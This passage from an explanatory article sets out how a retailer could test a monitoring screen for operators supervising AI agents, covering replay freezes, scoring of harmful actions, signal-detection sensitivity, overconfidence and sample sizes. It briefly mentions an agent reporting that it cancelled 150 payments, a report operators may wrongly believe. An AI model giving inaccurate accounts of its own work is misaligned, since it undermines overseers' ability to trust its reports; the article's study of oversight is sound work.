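| What nobody knows | How many of the other 28 agents have the outdated policy? | Unknown |

The last question shows whether an operator took "no overpayments found" to mean "these agents are healthy". If most operators get the same question wrong, the designer also knows which panel to fix.

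The method has drawbacks. A pause gives the operator time to think, and a question about the other 28 agents may prompt her to check them when the replay resumes. The retailer could freeze each replay once, near the end, or freeze only some replays and take its timings from the others. Hiding the screen also tests the operator's memory, whereas in real work she can look again. The retailer could ask a few questions with the screen visible, and time them as in the AgentGUI study, to measure how quickly she can find a fact she has forgotten.

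Li and colleagues cite research that sorts measures of awareness into direct questions, people's own ratings and observed behaviour. That research concludes that no single measure covers all three levels of awareness. They also cite manufacturing studies in which eye movements correlated strongly with standard measures of awareness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably showed who would fix a defect, so the retailer can do without eye trackers.

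### Scoring what operators do

**Time to the first correct action** should run from when the incident enters the queue until the operator takes an action on the agreed list. If an operator never takes a correct action, the retailer should record the full length of the replay as her time. Leaving her out could make a screen appear to speed people up when only the quickest operators succeeded with it.

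**Harmful actions** need their own count, because they may not show up in an average time. A view that saved a minute but led two operators to close a live incident would do more harm than good. Even if 20 operators handle 60 replays with the view and take no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 5% of replays, by the 3/*n* rule.

**Real incidents and false alarms.** *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to separate real problems from harmless events. The same approach gives a score for how well operators do this:

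sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate here is the share of real incidents in which the operator intervenes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless replays in which she does. Z again gives each rate's position on a normal curve. Suppose 20 operators take the test, producing 40 real incidents and 20 harmless replays on each screen. The table shows the dashboard's score and two possible results for the view.

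| | Real incidents with intervention | False alarms with intervention | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dashboard | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1.09 |
| View, result A | 34 of 40 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1.16 |
| View, result B | 34 of 40 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1.88 |

Only the false alarms distinguish the two results for the view. The designer should hope for result B, because in result A operators are hardly better at telling real incidents from harmless ones and just intervene more often. That may be acceptable if the intervention is a short suspension of refunds, but telling operators to intervene sooner might achieve the same thing without a new screen.

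**Confidence against accuracy.** After each answer, the operator can say how likely she is to be right, from 0% to 100%. Then:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

Suppose operators are right 60% of the time with the dashboard and report 65% confidence, then are right 75% of the time with the view and report 90%. Their overconfidence has risen from 5 points to 15. The view has made them more accurate but also less likely to notice when they are wrong. The retailer should measure confidence in wrong answers separately, since that is where it rose in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

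### How many people to test

When each person uses both screens, a rough formula for the number of people is:

people needed = 7.84 / *d*² + 2

Here *d* is the average difference between the screens divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the view saves operators two minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes across operators. Then *d* is 2/3, and the retailer needs about 20 people.

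By the same formula, a small study can detect only large effects. With 12 people, *d* has to be about 0.9, which in this example is a saving of 2.7 minutes. With 8 people, the saving has to be about 3.4 minutes. A small study that finds no clear difference may therefore have missed a useful one.

Yes-or-no results need more people. To detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of operators who suspended refunds in time, the retailer would need about 55 operators per screen if each operator used only one screen.

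A retailer with six on-call operators can't run either test on its own staff. It could recruit people with similar jobs elsewhere, or use its six operators to look for serious faults in the design. If four of the six believe the agent's report that it cancelled 150 payments, the panel needs changing, even if the result isn't statistically significant.

### Testing on real shifts

Replays always carry some bias because operators are more alert than usual. They know they are taking a test, and four of the six replays contain a real problem, whereas nearly everything is fine on an ordinary day. The retailer can reduce this bias with unannounced drills, in which a replay appears in the normal queue during a shift but its response buttons control only the simulation. Someone would need to be ready to end the drill if a real incident arrived.

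Alibaba's experiment shows that a company can also assign supervision at random in live work. The retailer could choose at random which shifts use the view. Serious incidents are too rare for this to produce a quick answer. At one a month, a year would give about six for each screen. Drills on the same shifts would give the retailer more to compare and show whether operators still open the view once it is no longer new.
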